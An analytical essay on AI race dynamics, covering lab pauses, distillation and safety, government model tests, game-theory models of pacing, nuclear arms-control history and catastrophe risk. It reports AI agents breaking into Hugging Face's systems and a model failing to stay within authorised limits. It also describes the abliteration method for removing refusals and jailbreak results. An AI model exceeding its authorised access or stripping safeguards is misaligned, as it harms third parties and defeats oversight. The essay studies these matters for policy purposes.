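In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the Armstrong model, in which the size of the lead determines how cautious the leader can be.

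Yet companies with close rivals stopped some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after more trouble with its agents. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

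The simplest version of the Armstrong model does not predict the August pauses. A company that cared only about being first would have kept training and released its AI. But the companies' situation differed somewhat from the one in Armstrong's model. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can expose its developer to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so stopping it is partly self-interest. The pauses also overlapped, so neither company fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. They were also short, since two weeks is little compared with the American lead over China, though it may matter more between two American companies whose best models are almost equally good.

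The pauses show that developers with a close rival can still be cautious once something has visibly gone wrong. They are weaker evidence of how developers treat dangers that give no warning. It is also impossible to observe how long OpenAI would have paused if it had been two years ahead of everyone else.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before. In his model, raising every company's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than the common rule would bring. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals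 slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

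## Do safety methods spread as fast as capabilities?

Companies that sell access to an AI model usually train it to refuse harmful requests and put safeguards around it, such as separate programs (classifiers) that screen questions and answers, and staff who can close accounts. A rival that distils the model doesn't get the surrounding safeguards, because they aren't part of the model. It may not get the refusals either. A company that wants better code asks for code, so it sees few refusals, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions removes those few.

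Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said the copied models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards" but published no test of the claim. It also said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to steer its own models away from censored topics. If so, a copier may use the stronger model to add the restrictions its own government wants and leave out those the original developer thought important.

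### What training does to refusals

DeepSeek's own distilled models are a useful example because the company has described how it made them. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek gave R1 safety training with a scoring model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It then trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's answers, but documented no safety training for them. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled model did worse on every safety test than the model DeepSeek had started from, so it had lost some of its original protection and R1's safety training had not made up for the loss.

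Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this more directly. They distilled three small models from larger ones of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Both teachers and students already had safety training. In one version the training text was plain, and in another it contained the special markers that chat models use to tell the user's words from their own. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with:

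| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Same data without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% | 32% |

These are the worst results; on two other sets of harmful requests, no distilled student complied more than 11% of the time. Copying seems to be only part of the problem, since two of the three students lost about as much of their tendency to refuse when they learned from the data set's own answers (last column). Any further training can make a model refuse harmful requests less often unless the developer works to prevent it.

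Refusals may also be hard to pass on because they are rare. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models trained to refuse whenever a secret trigger appeared. The teachers refused almost every time, but students trained on their text picked up little of this behavior. The students did pick up skill at standard tests, even when the text was only sequences of numbers. They inherited more of the refusals when they could learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a company copying a closed model usually can't see in full. A secret trigger differs from a harmful request, but both call for a refusal only in unusual circumstances.

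Distilled models can be less safe than ordinary ones in some ways and safer in others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often as ordinary ones on harmless prompts (10.5% against 4.9%), but in one attack designed to extract private information they leaked it in 50% of cases, against 97% for ordinary models. Developers can also use distillation to teach safety deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, and reports that the students learned its safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests. So a follower that loses the leader's safeguards can add new ones if it is willing to do the work.

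### Published weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can often reverse it easily.

One method, called abliteration, needs no retraining. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers as it works. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these lists for harmful and harmless prompts in 13 open chat models. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, scaled to length 1. If h is the model's list for a new prompt, the method replaces it with

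h′ = h − (h · r)r

This removes whatever part of h lies along r. The models then mostly stopped refusing, and their other abilities hardly suffered.

### What the government tests found

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When it used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get round refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests and the American reference models to 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI isn't neutral, because it is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself,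 so any filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't have affected the result.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks it had tried. But when CAISI simply set it to work turning known software flaws into attacks, it did not refuse in any of ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded.

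Kimi K3 is more worrying because it is more capable. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

Anthropic's prediction fits these results fairly well, but the tests can't show that distillation is the reason. The developers may also have spent less on safety or had other priorities. gpt-oss is open-weight too, and OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety rules before answering, so developers can release a model's weights and still give it safety training. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same model with and without distillation, then give both versions the same safety training.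 No government institute has published such a test.

The comparisons also depend on which safeguards the testers left on. In the GLM-5.2 refusal tests, the American models had their classifiers running, as they do for the public, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards trained into their weights. The results show fairly well what a criminal would encounter, but they are a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model. The Kimi K3 tests can't be used to compare refusals because the testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Anzen Research, which did a small independent audit of Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the filters of the company hosting the model.

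Safeguards on the original model may still limit the harmful abilities of its copies. Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than the best American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may explain this. If the original model refuses to write attacks, its outputs contain none for the copy to learn from.

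### Locks for nuclear weapons

If rivals tend to copy a technology without its safeguards, the leader could offer the safeguards separately. The United States had to decide whether to do this with the permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

In late 1960 a group from Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on West German aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, helped promote a coded lock that engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could build. President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The first ones were fairly simple switches with short codes. Later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses, and sit so deep inside it that a thief would probably wreck the warhead trying to bypass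 them.

A lock on a nuclear weapon is only useful if the weapon's owner wants it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the lock codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it cared more about launching quickly than about securing the missiles. The Air Force has disputed this. Britain, America's closest nuclear ally, used a key similar to a bicycle-lock key to arm some of its air-dropped bombs until it retired them in 1998.

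American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech in Michigan. Soviet engineers built locks of their own, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced them.

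### Why some transfers failed

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the United States has managed to share nuclear safety technology with some rivals but not others, depending on how complex the technology is. A simple device spreads as an idea, so a speech may be enough to share it. A complex one requires tacit knowledge, so engineers on both sides have to work together and trust each other enough to explain it without giving away weapon secrets. Ding studies American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan.

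Cooperation with Russia went furthest. Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in 1992, and their scientists became friends. A 1994 agreement let them exchange unclassified information about keeping warheads safe and secure. The United States also supplied Russia with protective containers and safer railway carriages for moving warheads.

China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about how American warheads work. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to civil nuclear safety and was "eager to learn". American laboratories began working with Chinese colleagues on guarding nuclear material, but the exchanges stopped after a congressional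 report accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

Later cooperation on civil nuclear material was also fragile. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official work. NTI still brings experts from both countries together there, most recently in July 2026.

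After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons with measures such as fences, detectors and training. It did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. American officials worried that sharing them might be illegal and might teach Pakistan too much, while Pakistanis worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

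Politics could explain much of this without Ding's theory. Russia in the 1990s was poor and on good terms with Washington, which would have made it easier for scientists to become friends. But relations with Moscow were very bad in 1962, and McNaughton could still give his speech. That is good evidence for the part of the theory about simple technology, but the part about complex technology is based on very few cases.

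### What AI developers can give away

Like the early locks, some AI safety methods can be copied mostly from a written description, and copying them doesn't make a rival's model more capable. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about nerve gas doesn't improve the model it protects. Meta has published the weights of its Llama Guard classifiers since 2023, and OpenAI and Alibaba released similar models in 2025.

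Classifiers are little help against someone who downloads a model and leaves the classifier off. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built protection into the model itself by removing text about biological threats before training, so the model never learned the material. The protection survived 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though the model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it. A rival could copy this method from the paper, and doing so would make its model slightly less capable in a dangerous field.

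Other safety methods are hard to separate from capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's preferences, partly as work on safety. Five years later, OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same method helped make ChatGPT a success, and every major rival now uses some version of it. Better ways of checking a model's work can also improve capability, because developers can use them to grade answers in reinforcement learning.

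A leader also has reasons to keep some safety-related information private. A detailed list of the questions that get past a classifier would show attackers how to evade it. Publishing a model's full reasoning would let outsiders look for signs of deception, but it would also give rivals the material they most want for training their own models to imitate it.

Developers already publish a good deal about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic release long safety reports with their main models. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six of DeepSeek's distilled models in Chinese and described safer versions of the whole R1 family.

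Chinese developers therefore have plenty of safety methods to copy, and the main obstacle may be a lack of incentive to use them. Zhipu reported GLM-5.2's programming scores when it released the model, but according to CAISI it published no results for the model's safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Customers can see at once if a model writes bad code, but most will never find out whether it would help someone attack a power station.

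## Can rivals agree to slow down?

Developers would have less reason to skimp on safety if they all had to follow the same rules or all agreed to pacing, which means advancing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, but not often.

### Why arms control is rare

If two countries both cut their weapons by half, neither becomes weaker relative to the other and both save money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that countries seldom do this because an agreement needs inspections, and inspections can endanger the country that allows them. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn where a country keeps its weapons and how to destroy them. Arms control is possible only if some amount of inspection is enough to reveal cheating but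 too little to help an attacker.

Iraq is one of their cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

### Atomic bombs, germs and missiles

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. Once the system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, with inspection to come later, and the talks were deadlocked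 by the end of the year.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this case well. The Americans would not disarm without inspections, and Stalin would have had to let foreigners survey his mines and factories while only the United States could have attacked them with atomic bombs. But he was already building his own bomb, so he might have refused any agreement that stopped him, even one without inspections.

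The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

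Even with inspectors, violations of the Biological Weapons Convention would have been hard to detect, because a germ weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory. Countries later negotiated an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

Missile launchers were easier to limit because satellites could count silos and submarines without inspectors on the ground. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites can't count, and both sides went on fitting more of them to each missile. In 1987 the two countries went further and banned all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They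 destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory.

Rivals need to be able to respond to cheating as well as catch it. An American assessment of a later missile treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters militarily, and having time to respond.

### Could companies slow down without a treaty?

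Two rival companies might slow down simply because a disaster would ruin both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when this would happen. In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good, and the risk may rise as that company gets further above the threshold.

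Suppose, with invented numbers, that both companies' profits grow by 20% a year when they race side by side, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If they stay exactly at the threshold, their profits grow by 10% a year and they run no risk. Racing adds another 10% of growth a year, so if the risk above the threshold is constant, they are both better off pacing when

yearly risk > (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when racing = 0.5 × 20% = 10%

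At low risk, the only equilibrium is for both companies to race. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither company would gain by changing alone.) At moderate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival will race regardless, the danger remains, and a company that stops racing only loses money.

When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company that was ahead would be creating the danger by itself, so it would do better to stop and wait. Its rival knows this, and so wouldn't believe that the company plans to race no matter what.

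Pacing is easier when safety progresses faster and when the companies are more patient. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance. Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress for some months before releasing a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more from cheating.

This model gives more reason for hope than the Armstrong model, mainly because the companies can watch and respond to each other instead of making one final choice. It also leaves out the harm to everyone else, and companies that cared about that harm would find pacing easier. But both companies in the model know how large the risk is, while real executives disagree enormously about it. An executive who thinks the risk is low will want to race even if everyone else is frightened. A visible accident can change such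 opinions quickly, as OpenAI's pauses suggest.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A pause between governments has a different problem, because either side could secretly resume capability research. In Gan's example, one government is six months behind the other. Both stop capability research, continue safety research and pay for monitoring.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' models looks the same throughout the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7.

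The game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, a country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 2.5 if both countries keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. If a country catches its rival in time, it restarts its own research and both end up racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance q of being caught in time satisfies

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

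The probability of catching a cheat, q, must therefore be at least 32%. If a cheat takes w months and monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the probability of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. The less time a cheat takes, the more monitoring is needed to deter it. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

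| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Gan also tries some changes:

| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts |
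|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the agreement worth more to both sides. The 31.8-month mark is near the end of the planned 36-month pause. After that point, a side that cheats would not have time to catch up before everyone restarts.

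These are scenario values, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the results change a lot with the inputs. With the follower that most resembled China in his earlier comparison, cooperation lasts only 8 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it, cooperation can't start unless the cost of monitoring falls.

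The example also assumes fairly mild dangers. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat to join doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

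High risk leads to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's it makes an agreement harder to enforce. The models differ in what a competitor can gain by cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line, and a company that gets ahead will itself want to stop if the danger is great. In Gan's model, a country can gain a lasting strategic advantage by cheating, and once it has started, it can't turn back. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a short lead in AI can be turned into permanent power, and nobody knows that yet.

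In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would last longer, but both would have to give up a lot of ordinary business.

### What people have proposed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of the industry, then cooperating globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman and Musk endorsed his suggestion to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him.

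Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, so he wants them to keep that lead "as large as possible". Qian, who quotes this passage, objects that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, since nobody has said how far ahead is far enough. Keeping a large lead also conflicts somewhat with slowing down, because the surest way to keep it is to go fast.

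Amodei had made a more modest proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June. He wanted independent testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Such a law would stop American companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

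According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter after Amodei's September essay, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics of pacing reply that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. This is a fair worry, because a newcomer can't overtake the leaders if every company has to move at the same speed.

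The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan uses his shrinking window to test Plan A. At his assumed growth rate, computing power would increase about 1,000-fold during the five-year pause, and a secret research programme would become 32 times faster. The pause would probably have to limit chips too, or be much cheaper to monitor than in his example.

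*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of trust to restrain rivals. It argues that a country about to gain overwhelming power from AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and escalate to bombing data centres. Since every country knows this, none would dare to seek such power. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

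The main objection is that AI progress is much harder to see than a nuclear attack. It is gradual and partly secret, so a government might strike too late, or strike a rival that was far from success. A strike could also start a war. It would destroy chips and buildings, but not researchers' knowledge or a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

Sabotage could still support an agreement. A country that catches a rival cheating but considers a race too dangerous could attack the rival's data centres without restarting its own research. If the threat were believable, it would provide the deterrent missing from Gan's high-risk case.

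In November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If the United States alone did this, Amodei's limit would apply.

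### How to check computing power

Nobody can see from outside what a company is training, but a large data centre is hard to hide. It can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so their records show roughly how many exist. Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and only audited centres could be used for training.

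Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips in a data centre but has secretly moved 1,000 of them somewhere else. If inspectors pick 300 from the list at random, the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so they would find at least one missing about 95% of the time.

A trusted server could also help to prove where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than about 300 km from the server. This works only if the chip has a secret key that its owner can't copy to another machine.

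Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit suggests a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, a short code that changes if the weights change but can't be used to work out the weights. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run. If the developer has lied about the run, the results won't match the fingerprints.

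Verification works best for chips that inspectors know about. Smuggled chips and chips made in China would make any declaration uncertain from the start. Training also keeps getting more efficient, so a limit on computing power that catches every dangerous training run today may miss some in a few years. Much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of a model producing answers, which inspectors could mistake for serving customers.

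Inspections of data centres also raise Coe and Vaynman's problem. The access an inspector needs to audit a training run may also let them steal the weights or learn how to sabotage the building. But the location of a large data centre is hardly a secret, and fingerprints and chip counts reveal much less than a tour would. Gan's model includes only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out this security risk.

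### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held the first round of their new AI dialogue in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

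Such a channel could be useful even though it doesn't limit anything. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first missile limits nine years later.

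On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest version of the United States' sharing of information about nuclear locks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that they announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

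Bessent is the source for the understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions, and VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar points out that the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Xi and President Biden had already made a similar agreement in November 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

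Neither side agreed to slow down. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is his administration's term for AI. At the summit, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

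The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The talks so far have covered testing, accidents and human control, which both governments can support while still racing. A limit on speed would need inspections, which would be hard for China to accept at the moment because inspectors who counted its chips would also find the smuggled ones. The United States could then use that information to cut off the supply.

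## Must an exponential arms race end in catastrophe?

Schmachtenberger expects rival groups to destroy civilisation if they never agree to slow down. Whether they would depends on how the yearly chance of disaster (the hazard) changes over time.

### How yearly risks add up

Add up the hazard over all the years in question and call the total H. The chance of getting through those years is

S = e^(−H)

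Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard starts at 1% a year:

| Hazard | Chance of surviving 50 years | 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 26% | about 0.01% | 0% |
| Halves every 20 years | 79% | 76% | 75% |

If the hazard keeps halving, H never rises above 0.01 × 20/ln 2, or 0.29, so there is a 75% chance that the disaster never happens.

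Schmachtenberger assumes that harm grows with power, so he expects something like the second row. A lower starting hazard would only delay the disaster. If it began at 0.1% and still doubled every 20 years, the chance of survival would drop below 50% after 93 years instead of 35.

The case in the first row also ends in catastrophe, because even if technology stopped advancing tomorrow, a small risk that never went away would eventually be fatal. So Schmachtenberger could be right about the outcome even if he is wrong about exponential growth. To avoid catastrophe, people have to keep reducing the hazard.

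### One bad invention

On Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger says that earlier civilisations, including Rome and the Maya, largely caused their own collapse. Each collapse was local, but today's supply chains connect the whole world.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds no case of an invention destroying the civilisation that made it, though European inventions ruined many peoples elsewhere. He thinks this may be luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

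Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept that secret for long or removed all the glass from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

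Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security is at stake.
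- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be one kind of black ball. Another is a weapon that gives whoever strikes first such an advantage that frightened governments use it. A third gives millions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up to ruin, as a much worse form of global warming might. A fourth has a hidden danger that nobody notices in time. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed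 that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

Rivalry between groups is clearly to blame only for the danger from weapons that reward striking first, though it can make the other kinds of ruinous invention worse. Even if all governments were friends, a lone fanatic could use a bomb that was easy to make. But a race could bring any ruinous invention sooner. If one major invention in 1,000 is ruinous, a world that makes ten a year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 20 a year, the chance falls to 37% after only 50 years.

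Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

### How close has nuclear war come?

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account from the crew, the captain wanted to use it, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

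In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

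It is hard to estimate the risk of war from these incidents. If there were ten of them and each had a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war was 18%. If each had a 20% chance, it was 89%. Historians still argue about how close the superpowers came to war, and in each incident somebody checked and stopped.

### What eighty-one years of survival can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and deterrence gets much of the credit. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first.

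But 81 years without a disaster is only limited reassurance. If the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been less than a 2% chance of avoiding disaster for that long, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 44%, so the record can hardly rule out a risk of that size, which would make a disaster in the next century more likely than not.

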